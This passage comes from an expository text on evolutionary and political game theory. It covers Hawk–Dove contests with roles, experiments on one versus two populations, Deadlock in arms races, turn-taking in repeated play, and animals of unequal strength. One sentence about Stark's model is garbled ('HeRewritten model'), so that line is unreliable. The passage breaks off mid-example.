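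Telling the roles apart may itself reduce an animal's payoff. Geritz calculates the largest loss an animal could accept to learn its role before each contest. For c between 1 and 2, the limit is (c − 1)/4 of the prize, or 0.075 when c = 1.3. If the loss is larger, an animal that skips the assessment and always plays Hawk does better.

These calculations also assume that every animal is sometimes the owner. Grafen, a zoologist at Oxford, argues that if winning contests matters greatly for reproduction, selection will not make an animal respect a difference that always makes it lose. An animal that will never breed unless it wins has little to lose by fighting. The objection is serious for a difference such as body size, which may last for life, but weaker for one such as who reached a patch of sunlight first.

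### Selten's theorem

Reinhard Selten showed that distinct roles rule out mixing in a much wider class of contests. In *A Note on Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Asymmetric Animal Conflicts*, Selten (1988) proved that an ESS must be pure under a condition called information asymmetry. This condition holds if two opponents always have different roles, even if an animal has incomplete information about its opponent's role. The paper first appeared as a working paper in 1978 and in a journal in 1980.

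Geritz gives a short proof for the case in which both animals know the roles. If a stable strategy randomises as intruder, all the moves it uses in that role must earn the same against an owner. A mutant that always makes just one of those moves as intruder, but behaves identically as owner, therefore does as well as the residents against residents. It also does as well as they do against other mutants, because an intruder only meets owners, and mutant owners behave like all the others. Selection therefore cannot remove the mutant, so the original strategy is not an ESS.

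In a single population, the mix of Hawks and Doves is stable because surplus Hawks meet each other. This effect is missing when intruders only meet owners, since surplus Hawks among the intruders never meet each other. If two owners or two intruders can sometimes meet, the effect returns in those meetings, and a stable strategy may randomise in them.

### Testing one population against two

Oprea and colleagues tested these predictions on students in California, in eight sessions of 10 or 12 people. Two Hawks earned 0 each, two Doves earned 9 each, and when a Hawk met a Dove, the Hawk earned 15 and the Dove 3. On the scale used here, c is 1.5 and the equilibrium mix is two-thirds Hawk. Subjects could change their move at any moment during each two-minute period, and earned the average payoff against all their current opponents. Those opponents were everyone else in the session for ten periods,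 and only the members of a second group for the other ten. Nobody told the subjects which arrangement was in force, and the screen gave no obvious clue.

| | One population | Two populations |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted share of Hawks | 67% | 100% in one group, 0% in the other |
| Gap between the groups at the end of a period | 23 points | 60 points |
| Payoffs earned, as a share of the maximum | 55% | 77% |

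In one population, the share of Hawks reached about 67% within seconds and stayed there. The gap of 23 points is close to the 21 that chance alone would produce. Most individuals seem to have settled on one move instead of randomising, so the mix came from different individuals choosing different moves. With two populations, the groups partly separated, and the gap between them was still growing when time ran out.

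The length of play probably matters. In an earlier experiment by Friedman, which Oprea and colleagues summarise, subjects played only 10 to 16 rounds, and two populations came within one player of a pure equilibrium in 14% of cases.

The starting point also mattered, as the theory predicts. The computer assigned each subject's first move at random. When these moves favoured the equilibrium that the groups had reached in the previous period, the groups returned to it about 90% of the time. When the moves clearly favoured the other equilibrium, the groups reached each of the two about equally often.

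Most real populations are neither fully mixed nor fully separate. Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection with Coupled Populations in Hawk-Dove Games*, let each player's payoff come partly from their own group and partly from the other. The mix loses its stability when the other group's weight passes 1/2, because a difference between the groups then feeds on itself faster than competition within each group can remove it. With c = 1.5, the pure equilibria become stable at a weight of 2/3. In between, the theory predicts a hybrid, with one group all Hawk and the other still mixed. In six sessions with 144 subjects in total, the gap in Hawk play over the last minute was:

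| Weight of the other group | Predicted gap | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.2 and 0.4 | 0 | 0 to 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.31, 0.37 and 0.65 in three sessions, about 0.15 in the others |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.70 to 0.95 in five sessions, 0.45 in one |
| 1 | 1 | 0.93 on average |

Play at the two extremes was close to the theory's predictions, but the hybrid did not appear reliably. Most of the shortfall at weights of 0.8 and 1 came from the Dove groups, where some people kept playing Hawk at a loss. Benndorf and colleagues suggest that these players were trying to push play towards the equilibrium that favoured their own group.

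Subjects also played Hawk less often than expected wherever the theory predicted mixing. Benndorf and Martínez-Martínez (2017), in *Perturbed best response dynamics in a hawk–dove game*, attribute both this bias and the incomplete separation to noise in people's choices. Random errors pull the share of Hawk choices towards one half, below the predicted two thirds.

Unlike animals, these subjects could watch a live graph of what their opponents were doing. This difference could matter, because *Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games* shows that two populations can settle at a mix instead of a pure equilibrium if individuals change their move only occasionally and base the change on the payoffs from a few past encounters. Whether the mix is stable therefore depends on how individuals learn as well as on the payoffs.

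### Red and blue players

*Some Experimental Evidence on the Evolution of Discrimination* (Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis, 2002) tested whether people would use a meaningless label to tell groups apart when the computer did not separate them, as it had in the two-population experiments. The 640 subjects, mostly students in Sydney, played in sessions of 16 to 26. In 24 of the 32 sessions, each subject drew a red or blue card at random and saw the opponent's colour before every round. Opponents changed each round, and half of all meetings were between players of different colours. The payoffs correspond to c = 3, so in the mixed equilibrium each player chooses Hawk a third of the time.

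In 15 of the 16 sessions that began with this game, players of one colour came to play Hawk and players of the other came to play Dove when they met. This pattern took an average of about 16 of the 32 rounds to settle. Over all rounds, 51.8% of meetings paired a Hawk with a Dove, compared with 39.8% in the matching sessions without colours. The share would have been 72% if players had always followed the convention when their colours differed and played the mixed equilibrium when they matched, but the observed figure includes the early rounds, before a convention had formed.

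Players without labels chose Hawk 49% to 51% of the time, well above the one third that the mixed equilibrium predicts. Noise would explain this too, since errors push any rate towards one half. But a rate this close to one half gives little support to that equilibrium.

The other eight colour sessions began with a version with a third move. If both players chose it, each got 3, more than in any equilibrium, but a player could get 4 by playing Hawk against it. A colour convention emerged in only one of these sessions. Neither the Nash equilibria nor the replicator equation explains why the order of the games matters so much. Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis suggest that people form ideas of what is fair in the first game and carry them into the second.

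Play after a convention had formed fits that suggestion. When players moved on to the game with the third move, the colour label still prevented most fights between favoured and disfavoured players, and 81% of their late meetings ended with one Hawk and one Dove. Two disfavoured players chose the cooperative move together in 90% of their meetings, and two favoured players did so in only 4%. Favoured players had learned to expect surrender, and when they met each other, both chose Hawk 51% of the time, where the mixed equilibrium predicts 11%.

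## Two rival states that both prefer to arm

Two equally matched animals can never be in a Deadlock, but two equally matched states in an arms race can be. Each state either arms or holds back, and arming counts as defecting. Suppose that each would most like to arm alone. Its second choice is for both to arm and its third is for both to hold back. The worst outcome is to hold back while the rival arms. With T = 3, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0, the table is:

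| | Column holds back | Column arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Row holds back** | 1, 1 | 0, 3 |
| **Row arms** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Row gets 2 more by arming than by holding back, whatever Column does, and the same is true of Column. Arming is therefore dominant for both states, and mutual arming is the only Nash equilibrium.

No other cell is better for both states than mutual arming. Mutual restraint would leave each state 1 worse off, and if only one state arms, it gains 1 while its rival loses 2. Mutual arming also has the highest combined payoff, 4, so no lottery over the four cells could give both states an average payoff above 2.

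### What a state's own weapons are worth

A simple model can produce these numbers. Suppose that a state's weapons are worth n to it, after their cost, whatever the rival does. Suppose also that a state gains a by being the only one armed, and that its rival loses the same amount. If mutual restraint counts as 0, then

T = n + a, P = n, R = 0, S = −a

When both states arm, neither is ahead, so a drops out. The ordering then depends on n:

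| Net value of a state's own weapons (n) | Payoff ordering | Game |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | T > P > R > S | Deadlock |
| Between −a and 0 | T > R > P > S | PD |
| Below −a | R > {T, S} > P | Harmony |

With n = 1 and a = 1, the payoffs are 2, 1, 0 and −1, and adding 1 to each gives the table above.

A state's weapons might be worth more than they cost because they also deter a third country, or because they benefit people at home who influence policy. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, notes that arms suppliers and defence planners tend to resist cancelling a weapons system even when the cancellation is a response to a rival's actions. If such groups decide policy, n can be positive for the government even if the country as a whole would be better off without the weapons.

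### The same arms race as a Prisoner's Dilemma

With n = −1 and a = 2, weapons are a net burden, but being ahead is worth more than they cost. Adding 2 to each payoff gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 again, with the two middle values in different cells:

| Outcome | Row's payoff in Deadlock | Row's payoff in the PD |
|---|---|---|
| Row arms alone | 3 | 3 |
| Both arm | 2 | 1 |
| Both hold back | 1 | 2 |
| Row holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

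A state gains 2 by arming in the Deadlock and 1 in the PD, whatever the rival does. Both states therefore arm in both games, and an observer who sees only that they have armed can't tell which game they are playing.

Each state would gain 1 from an enforceable treaty to hold back if the game is a PD, but lose 1 if it is a Deadlock. This test distinguishes the two games only if the treaty is enforceable. In a single round of the PD, each state would break an unenforced treaty, so failed talks are weak evidence of a Deadlock because a state might refuse to sign when it expects the other to cheat.

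### Deadlock in the study of arms races

Oye's paper introduced a collection of studies on how states cooperate without an authority above them. Oye defines cooperation as deliberate policy coordination, which matters only under two conditions. Both states must prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection (R > P), or there is nothing to gain. They must also prefer defecting alone to cooperating alone (T > S), or they would reach the good outcome without coordinating. Deadlock fails the first condition. If the United States and the Soviet Union both prefer an arms race to arms control, Oye concludes, conflict is inevitable and "cooperation" has no meaning. The same applies to trade between governments that believe in self-sufficiency and so prefer mutual protection to open markets. Even one such government is enough to rule out a mutual gain. This one-sided case arises below with animals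 of unequal strength.

Oye also cites the political scientist Harrison Wagner's warning that scholars apply the PD, Chicken and the Stag Hunt too readily. When they observe a conflict, they should first ask whether the two sides have any common interest, and only then ask why the sides failed to act on it. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't show that any particular arms race is a Deadlock.

Whether two states are in a PD or a Deadlock determines which remedies can help. Inspections and promises of reciprocity can help in a PD, because both states want the mutual restraint that these measures protect. In a Deadlock neither state wants it, so only a change in the payoffs can help. Oye's examples of such changes include the SALT I arms talks, in which American negotiators tried to teach their Soviet counterparts the logic of mutual assured destruction, the idea that each side is safe if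 neither can escape retaliation. In the model above, a state that came to believe that extra weapons added nothing to its security would have a lower n.

Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, classify arms races by the preferences of the states involved. Like Hall and colleagues in their work on animals, they name each player's preference ordering after a game and then combine the two orderings. They leave out Chicken because its mutual defection is too unstable to describe a race that lasts for years, although they add that some excluded games can produce arms races when states have imperfect information. They then ask how well unilateral action, tacit bargaining and negotiation can slow each kind of race. They draw their examples from races that did not end in war, citing a list by Samuel Huntington that includes England and France from 1840 to 1866 and Argentina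 and Chile from 1890 to 1902. Leaving out races that ended in war may exclude some of the clearest Deadlocks, if states that prefer conflict to compromise are more likely to go to war.

Majeski, in *Asymmetric Power Among Agents and the Generation and Maintenance of Cooperation* (2004), describes the crisis before the Gulf War as a Deadlock. The United States was determined to force Iraq out of Kuwait, Iraq was apparently determined to stay despite likely defeat, and both preferred fighting to a settlement. Majeski also cites a claim by Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane that the Stag Hunt, Chicken and Deadlock are the predominant games in international relations. But a war, like an arms race, doesn't prove that the game is a Deadlock. To identify the game, we need evidence of what each government wanted.

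### The disarmament talks of 1955

By May 1955 the United States and the Soviet Union were close to agreement on the main terms of a disarmament treaty, but the talks failed. In *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, Evangelista (1990) concludes from declassified American documents that the United States did not favour an agreement then, and that the game was therefore a Deadlock and not a PD. The documents include records of National Security Council meetings and a memorandum to President Eisenhower from the Secretary of Defense, dated 28 June 1955. The government did not release the full memorandum until 1989, so before then outsiders could read each side's public proposals but not everything American officials had said about them in private.

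These documents contain more evidence about the American ordering than about the Soviet one. If only the United States preferred to go on arming, a treaty was still impossible, but the game was not the symmetric Deadlock in the table.

Evangelista uses the case to argue against two well-known strategies for cooperation, Tit-for-Tat and GRIT. In GRIT, a state makes a series of small unilateral concessions to overcome the other side's mistrust. Both strategies are meant for states that prefer mutual restraint. Evangelista also objects that Tit-for-Tat treats each state as a single actor and so ignores domestic pressure to arm. One of the documents, from December 1954, sets out where the State and Defense Departments disagreed about arms control. A government's payoff ordering may therefore depend on which officials win the argument, and can change if other officials later prevail.

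### Rivals who misread each other

Two states can also arm because each is wrong about what the other wants. Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, used survey data from the United States Senate and from people standing in for the Soviet political elite. The answers suggested what Plous calls a perceptual dilemma, in which each side most prefers mutual disarmament but believes that the other most wants to arm alone. If each state would also rather arm than be the only one to disarm, both have the Stag Hunt ordering. Each then arms because it expects the other to, even though arming is not a dominant strategy for either.

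Both states would welcome a treaty in this case, as in the PD, but they might not need anyone to enforce it. Each would comply as long as it trusted the other to do the same. The evidence is weaker on the Soviet side, where stand-ins answered for the leaders. Politicians may also tell a survey that they want disarmament, whatever they prefer in private.

A concession by one state can help identify a perceptual dilemma. In a single round of the PD or Deadlock, a state arms even if it knows that its rival is holding back, whereas a state that wants mutual disarmament also holds back. Plous (1987) tested this idea in a second paper, *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, with an experiment that compared two strategies. The first matched the other player's moves, and the second cooperated unconditionally before it started matching. The opening concessions drew more cooperation in a perceptual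 dilemma than in a PD.

### What repetition reveals

Repeated play can distinguish a PD from a Deadlock, but concessions in a single round can't. Majeski simulated both games with payoffs of 3, 1, −1 and −3, a rescaling of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Each run began with 60 simulated states scattered over a grid of 400 cells. Each state played its immediate neighbours repeatedly and cooperated with a probability that depended on the outcome of their last round. Successful states copied themselves, and one copy in five had slightly different probabilities.

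In the PD, cooperation rose above 95% in 26 of 30 runs, although in 17 of those it later collapsed at least once. In the Deadlock, it fell below 5% in all 30 runs and stayed there. Majeski found this unsurprising. States in a repeated PD can sustain cooperation by threatening to go back to mutual defection. In a Deadlock, that threat doesn't work because both states prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

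### Taking turns to defect

Game theorists have paid little attention to Deadlock. Oye attributes this to how directly the outcome follows from the payoffs. Each player does best by defecting, and mutual defection gives both more than mutual cooperation would, so there seems to be no puzzle. Stark (2010), in *Dilemmas of Partial Cooperation*, notes that Anatol Rapoport called the ordering "almost trivial" in his classification of these games. Stark accepts that a single round of Deadlock poses no dilemma, but argues that repeated play does if T + S > 2P.

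Take T = 5, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 1, 1 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Defecting is still dominant, and no cell gives both players more than the 2 they get from mutual defection. But the two players together get 5 when only one of them defects, and 4 when both do. If they take turns being the only one to defect, each averages 2.5.

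Payoffs like these can arise when one player's help makes the other's less useful. Stark starts from the biologists' model, in which a cooperator loses c to give the other player b. HeRewritten model gives each player only a fraction of b if both cooperate. Suppose c = 2 and b = 3, and help is worth only 1 to each player when both give it. Adding 2 to every payoff then gives the table above. One of Stark's examples of partial cooperation is the meerkat. Single meerkats keep watch for danger while others share food, and a second lookout would presumably add much less safety than the first.

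Stark calls such games partial cooperation dilemmas, because defecting is dominant but the group does best when only some players cooperate. The family also includes PDs in which T + S > 2R, and versions of Route Choice, a traffic game with the ordering T > P > S > R, in which T + S > 2P.

Stark shows the dilemma by letting the players meet twice. If each must fix both moves in advance, Row's total payoffs are as follows, where CD means cooperating first and then defecting:

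| Row's plan | Column plays CC | Column plays CD | Column plays DC | Column plays DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CC** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **CD** | 6 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| **DC** | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| **DD** | 10 | 7 | 7 | 4 |

DD is each player's best plan whatever the other does, so both choose it and get 4 each. If one played CD and the other DC, each would get 5, but either could get 7 by switching to DD. Playing Deadlock twice is therefore enough to create the same conflict between individual and joint interest as in the PD.

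Players who cannot coordinate their turns can still gain a little by randomising. Stark's formula for the best common probability of cooperating gives 1/4 in this example, and each player then averages 2.125. That is more than the 2 they get from mutual defection but well short of the 2.5 they average by taking turns. Each player would still do better by defecting every time if the other kept randomising.

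### How patient the players must be

Turn-taking breaks down if both players know which round is the last. The player due to cooperate in that round will defect instead, to get 2 rather than 0. Neither player then has anything to gain by cooperating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round.

When there is no known last round, the result depends on how much the players care about the future. The discount factor δ, which lies between 0 and 1, is the present value of one unit of payoff received a round later. It is higher for patient players and for players who are likely to meet again. Suppose the players take turns, and both will defect forever if either breaks the pattern.

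The player who is due to cooperate has the strongest reason to break it. Keeping to the pattern gives that player S now, T in the next round, and so on:

S + δT + δ²S + δ³T + … = (S + δT)/(1 − δ²)

Defecting gives P now, because the other player is also defecting, and P in every later round:

P + δP + δ²P + … = P/(1 − δ)

The player keeps to the pattern if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ², which equals (1 − δ)(1 + δ), gives

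S + δT ≥ (1 + δ)P

δ(T − P) ≥ P − S

δ ≥ (P − S)/(T − P)

In the example, the threshold is (2 − 0)/(5 − 2) = 2/3. At δ = 0.9, the player whose turn it is to cooperate gets about 23.7 from keeping to the pattern and 20 from breaking it. At δ = 0.5, the figures are about 3.3 and 4, so that player defects. The player whose turn it is to defect has no reason to cooperate instead, since doing so would cut that player's payoff from 5 to 1 and end the arrangement. The threat of permanent defection is credible because defecting is the best reply to an opponent who will always defect.

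The players must still agree on who cooperates first. At δ = 0.9, the player who defects first gets about 26.3 in total and the other gets 23.7. They could decide by coin toss, as the two drivers at the snowdrift could.

The same ratio appears in Stark's analysis of relatives. If each animal weights its partner's payoff by their relatedness, r, cooperators and defectors can coexist in this kind of Deadlock when r > (P − S)/(T − P). A cooperator gives up P − S so that its partner gains T − P, whereas a player who takes turns gives up P − S to gain T − P one round later. Full sisters among ants and bees, whose relatedness is 3/4, meet a threshold of 2/3, but full siblings in most animals, whose relatedness is 1/2, do not. Stark finds that competition between groups cannot maintain the mixture, because a cooperator does worse than a defector even when they are in different groups. In the example,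 a cooperator gets at most 1 and a defector at least 2.

### When turn-taking cannot help

The threshold is below 1 only if T + S > 2P. In the arms race with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, it is (2 − 0)/(3 − 2) = 2, which no discount factor can reach. Two states that took turns arming would average 1.5 each, compared with 2 if both always armed. Majeski's Deadlock is the same game on another scale, so those simulations could not have shown whether states would learn to take turns when doing so gives both a higher average payoff than always arming.

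Turn-taking cannot beat mutual arming in any Deadlock that fits the arms-race model above. The armed state's gain from its lead equals the other state's loss, so T + S equals n, while 2P equals 2n. Turn-taking could do better only if the gain from being ahead exceeded the loss from being behind by more than n. Even then, an arms race is a poor setting for it. Oye points out that arguments from repeated play require each round to leave later payoffs roughly unchanged, and a surprise attack changes them. A state that held back for its turn would have to trust its armed rival not to attack before the roles changed.

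In a Deadlock over a prize, the two states can't gain by taking turns either. If the prize is worth 1, then T + S = 1, and a Deadlock requires P to be above 1/2, so 2P is greater than T + S.

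## Two animals of unequal strength

Both states in the arms race preferred arming to mutual restraint because weapons were valuable to each state whatever its rival did. An animal strong enough to expect more than half the food from a fight has a simpler reason to prefer fighting to sharing. Its opponent must then expect less than half, so the two animals face different games in the same contest.

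Hall and colleagues built their version of the Hawk–Dove game for two animals of unequal strength. Biologists had usually used Hawk–Dove to explain contests with winners and losers, and the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma to explain sharing. Hall and colleagues wanted one model to explain both, in which the cost of fighting and the difference in strength determine which game each animal faces.

### A fight with a winner and a loser

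In the contest between equals, two Hawks each received half the prize minus half the cost of the fight. Hall and colleagues replace this with a fight that one animal wins. The winner takes the prize, still worth 1, and incurs a cost cW, for a payoff of 1 − cW. The loser gets nothing and incurs a cost cL, for a payoff of −cL. Both costs are positive and the same for every animal of the species, and winning always gives a higher payoff than losing.

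The animals differ only in their chance of winning. A wins with probability pA and B with probability 1 − pA. These chances depend on the animals' resource-holding potential (RHP), biologists' term for fighting ability. One simple rule sets pA equal to A's RHP divided by the sum of both animals' RHPs, so an animal with twice its opponent's RHP wins two fights in three.

A's expected fighting payoff is the average of its payoffs from winning and losing, weighted by their probabilities:

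μA = pA(1 − cW) + (1 − pA)(−cL)

μA = −cL + pA(1 − cW + cL)

B wins whenever A loses, so

μB = (1 − pA)(1 − cW) + pA(−cL)

μB = 1 − cW − pA(1 − cW + cL)

When pA rises, A gains what B loses, and the sum of the two payoffs stays at 1 − cW − cL. This is the prize minus the two animals' combined cost of fighting, so cW + cL is the total cost c from the contest between equals. Setting pA to 1/2 gives each animal (1 − c)/2, as before.

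The stage game is:

| | B plays Hawk | B plays Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays Hawk** | μA, μB | 1, 0 |
| **A plays Dove** | 0, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |

Strength affects only the cell in which both animals fight, so it can change an animal's payoff ordering. Majeski instead models power by giving powerful states uniformly higher payoffs in all four outcomes. This helps a powerful state survive but doesn't change its ranking of the outcomes or its best replies.

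The table assumes that both animals know pA, perhaps because each can judge the other's size by sight. Animals that have to fight to find out who is stronger need several rounds, so their case falls under the repeated contest.

### Ten orderings, five with A the stronger

An animal is in a Snowdrift game if its fighting payoff is below 0, a PD if it is between 0 and 1/2, and a Deadlock if it is between 1/2 and 1. This gives nine combinations for two animals, but the payoffs cannot both be above 1/2 because μA + μB is less than 1, so eight remain. In two of these, both payoffs are in the same range, either below 0 or between 0 and 1/2, and either animal's payoff can be the larger. Counting these two combinations twice gives ten orderings.

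Swapping the names A and B turns five of the ten into the other five. Since μA is larger than μB exactly when pA is above 1/2, we can call the stronger animal A and keep five:

| Fighting payoffs | Game | Nash equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| μB < μA < 0 | Snowdrift | A Hawk and B Dove; A Dove and B Hawk; one mixed |
| μB < 0 < μA < 1/2 | PD–Snowdrift | A Hawk and B Dove |
| μB < 0 and 1/2 < μA | Deadlock–Snowdrift | A Hawk and B Dove |
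| 0 < μB < μA < 1/2 | PD | Both Hawk |
| 0 < μB < 1/2 < μA | Deadlock–PD | Both Hawk |

### Finding the equilibria by elimination

Hawk is dominant for any animal whose fighting payoff is above 0. In the PD–Snowdrift game that is true of A, so we can delete A's Dove row:

| | B plays Hawk | B plays Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays Hawk** | μA, μB | 1, 0 |

B now chooses between payoffs of μB and 0. Since μB is negative, B plays Dove, which leaves only the cell in which A takes the prize. The Deadlock–Snowdrift game has the same outcome, because the elimination doesn't depend on how μA compares with 1/2.

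In the PD and in Deadlock–PD, μB is also above 0, so Dove is dominated for both animals. Deleting A's Dove row and B's Dove column leaves the fight as the only outcome.

No equilibrium can contain a dominated move, so these four games have no mixed equilibria. In the Snowdrift game both fighting payoffs are negative, so neither animal has a dominated move and the game has the same three equilibria as the drivers' game. In one of the pure equilibria the stronger animal, A, yields to the weaker. When μA is above 0, that equilibrium disappears because A would rather fight than yield.

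### From an even match to a certain win

To see how the game changes with strength, keep the winner's cost at 0.1 and raise pA from 0.5, an even match, to 1. Hall and colleagues use losers' costs of 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2 as their examples. With cL = 1.2,

μA = −1.2 + 2.1pA and μB = 0.9 − 2.1pA

At pA = 0.5 both payoffs are −0.15. This is the Snowdrift game between equals with c = 1.3. A's payoff reaches 0 at pA = 1.2/2.1, or about 0.571, and 1/2 at pA = 1.7/2.1, or about 0.810. B's payoff starts below 0 and falls as pA rises, so B has the Snowdrift ordering throughout.

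The same steps give the boundaries for the other two costs:

| Cost of losing (cL) | Boundary (pA) | Change of game | A's best replies | B's best replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.571 | Snowdrift to PD–Snowdrift | Hawk becomes dominant | Same |
| 1.2 | 0.810 | PD–Snowdrift to Deadlock–Snowdrift | Same | Same |
| 0.6 | 0.600 | PD to PD–Snowdrift | Same | Now Dove against a Hawk |
| 0.6 | 0.733 | PD–Snowdrift to Deadlock–Snowdrift | Same | Same |
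| 0.2 | 0.636 | PD to Deadlock–PD | Same | Same |
| 0.2 | 0.818 | Deadlock–PD to Deadlock–Snowdrift | Same | Now Dove against a Hawk |

In each example, A's payoffs switch to the Deadlock ordering once, and neither animal's best strategy changes when they do. A was already playing Hawk, and B's choice doesn't depend on whether A prefers fighting to sharing. Best replies change only where one animal's payoff from fighting crosses 0.

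When the loser's cost is 0.6 or 0.2, B's payoff is the one that crosses 0, and A benefits. If cL = 0.6 and pA is just below 0.6, both animals fight, and A averages about 0.3 while B averages slightly more than 0. Just above 0.6, B yields. B's payoff barely changes, but A's jumps to 1 because neither animal incurs the costs of a fight.

B yields to a Hawk when μB is negative, and rearranging that condition gives

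pA/(1 − pA) > (1 − cW)/cL

The left side is the odds that A wins. B gives up only if these odds are better than 4.5 to 1 when cL = 0.2, or 1.5 to 1 when cL = 0.6. When cL = 1.2, the threshold is 0.75 to 1, so B would yield to a Hawk even if B were slightly more likely to win than to lose.

### The weaker animal decides whether there is a fight

Take a pair in which A wins 70% of fights, and vary only the cost of losing:

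| Cost of losing (cL) | μA | μB | Game | What happens | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.13 | Deadlock–PD | They fight | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.45 | −0.15 | PD–Snowdrift | B yields | 1 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.27 | −0.57 | PD–Snowdrift | B yields | 1 | 0 |

A does worst when losing a fight causes little harm, even though its own payoff from fighting is then at its highest. If losing were more harmful, A would also suffer more from a lost fight, but B would choose not to fight. A's ordering alone is a poor guide to how well A does, since in this table A has the Deadlock ordering only in the row where it gets the least.

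If cW is below 1/2, the total cost, cW + cL, also determines which games a pair can be in as the gap in strength widens. A Deadlock–PD game needs μA above 1/2 and μB above 0, so the two payoffs must add up to more than 1/2. Their sum is 1 − cW − cL, so the total cost must be below 1/2. If the total cost is between 1/2 and 1, the pair starts in a PD and passes through PD–Snowdrift instead. If it is above 1, the pair starts in a Snowdrift game. All three routes end in Deadlock–Snowdrift, because an animal certain to win gets 1 − cW from a fight and an animal certain to lose gets −cL.

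If fighting lowers the winner's payoff by more than half the prize's value, A never reaches a Deadlock, however strong it is. If fighting lowers the winner's payoff by more than the prize's full value, both animals stay in the Snowdrift game even when A is certain to win.

How common each game is depends on how strength varies in the population. If RHPs follow an exponential distribution, with many weak animals and a few very strong ones, every value of pA is equally likely. Hall and colleagues use this even spread in their main simulations. The width of each range of pA then gives the share of pairs in each game:

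| Cost of losing (cL) | Closely matched pairs | Pairs in between | Very unequal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Snowdrift, 14% | PD–Snowdrift, 48% | Deadlock–Snowdrift, 38% |
| 0.6 | PD, 20% | PD–Snowdrift, 27% | Deadlock–Snowdrift, 53% |
| 0.2 | PD, 27% | Deadlock–PD, 36% | Deadlock–Snowdrift, 36% |

With cL = 0.2, about 64% of pairs fight in a single round. With cL = 0.6, 20% fight, and the weaker animal gives way in the rest. With cL = 1.2, the model does not determine the result for 14% of pairs, and the weaker animal gives way in the others.

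### Why both animals cannot be in a Deadlock

At least one of the two animals must prefer an equal split to a fight. If both preferred to fight, as in a Deadlock, each would expect more than 1/2 from a fight, and their expected payoffs would total more than 1. But a fight over a prize worth 1 yields a total of only 1 − cW − cL.

This holds even if one animal values the food more because it is hungrier. If we measure each animal's payoffs as a share of the prize's value to that animal, an animal that wins with probability pA expects pA minus its costs from a fight, so its fighting payoff is always below its chance of winning. The two animals' chances add up to 1, so they cannot both be above 1/2. A hungrier animal's costs are smaller relative to the prize's value, but hunger alone can never put an evenly matched animal in a Deadlock.

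Animals could escape this limit, as the two armed states did, if fighting gave them some benefit besides the prize, such as a reputation that deterred others. The model excludes such benefits because both costs are positive.

Two animals can still both believe they are in a Deadlock. With cW = 0.1 and cL = 0.2, this happens when each thinks it wins more than 63.6% of the time, so at least one of them must be overestimating its chances.

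### What the equal split contributes

A's Deadlock ordering also depends on how two Doves divide the prize. Hall and colleagues give each Dove half, which is natural between equals but less natural when one animal wins most of its fights. Suppose instead that when both animals play Dove, A gets a share s and B gets the rest. A's payoffs are then T = 1, R = s, P = μA and S = 0, and if s is larger than μA, A has the PD ordering.

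With cW = 0.1, cL = 0.2 and pA = 0.7, A expects 0.57 from a fight and B expects 0.13. If A's share is 0.7, the table becomes:

| | B plays Hawk | B plays Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays Hawk** | 0.57, 0.13 | 1, 0 |
| **A plays Dove** | 0, 1 | 0.7, 0.3 |

Both animals now prefer sharing to fighting, so the Deadlock–PD game has become a PD. But Hawk is still dominant for both. A gets 1 instead of 0.7 by playing Hawk against a Dove, and 0.57 instead of 0 against a Hawk. The larger share makes an agreement to share better for A than a fight, but in a single round A still does better by breaking it.

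Both animals prefer sharing to a fight whenever A's share is above μA and below 1 − μB. A share equal to A's chance of winning is always in this range, because each animal's fighting payoff is below its chance of winning. In the example, the range is between 0.57 and 0.87. Its width, 0.3, is the total payoff the two animals lose by fighting.

The political scientist James Fearon found the same range for states in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Suppose state A wins a war against state B with probability p, and the war costs A an amount a and B an amount b. A expects p − a from fighting, and B expects 1 − p − b. Both states do better than war under any settlement that gives A between p − a and p + b. Such settlements always exist because wars are costly, and Fearon asks why states sometimes fail to reach one. Fey and Kenkel describe the resulting view of war as a failure of bargaining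 as one of the main tenets of research on international conflict.

Fearon offers three kinds of answer. Leaders may have reason to misrepresent what they know about their own strength, they may be unable to commit to a settlement, or the prize may be impossible to divide. The fixed equal split is a mild case of an indivisible prize, since A can receive all, half or none of the food, but not 0.7 of it. The animals could get round this with a lottery that gave A the whole prize with probability 0.7. However, this would create a commitment problem, because both fighting payoffs are above 0 and the loser of the lottery would therefore do better to fight than to accept nothing.

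The comparison with Fearon works less well when B has the Snowdrift ordering. B then yields to a Hawk, so A can take the whole prize without a fight. No division could make A better off than that, even one that A prefers to fighting. Oye's point that one government with Deadlock preferences is enough to rule out a mutual gain holds when the terms are fixed. If the terms can change, a Deadlock–PD pair can find better ones, but a Deadlock–Snowdrift pair still has nothing to gain from looking for them.

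### Drivers with unequal costs

The snowdrift can produce the same unequal games. In *Asymmetric Evolutionary Games*, McAvoy and Hauert (2015) put it on a slope, so that one driver shovels downhill and the other uphill. Getting home is worth the same b to both, but clearing the whole road would take one driver more effort than the other. If both shovel, they start from opposite sides and stop when they meet. McAvoy and Hauert suggest a fair division in which the driver with the harder job clears less snow, so that both spend the same effort.

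In one of their examples b is 5 and the two costs are 70/13 (about 5.38) and 34/13 (about 2.62), on either side of b. Let A be the driver with the higher cost. Under the fair division A clears about a third of the snow, B clears the rest, and each pays 1.76:

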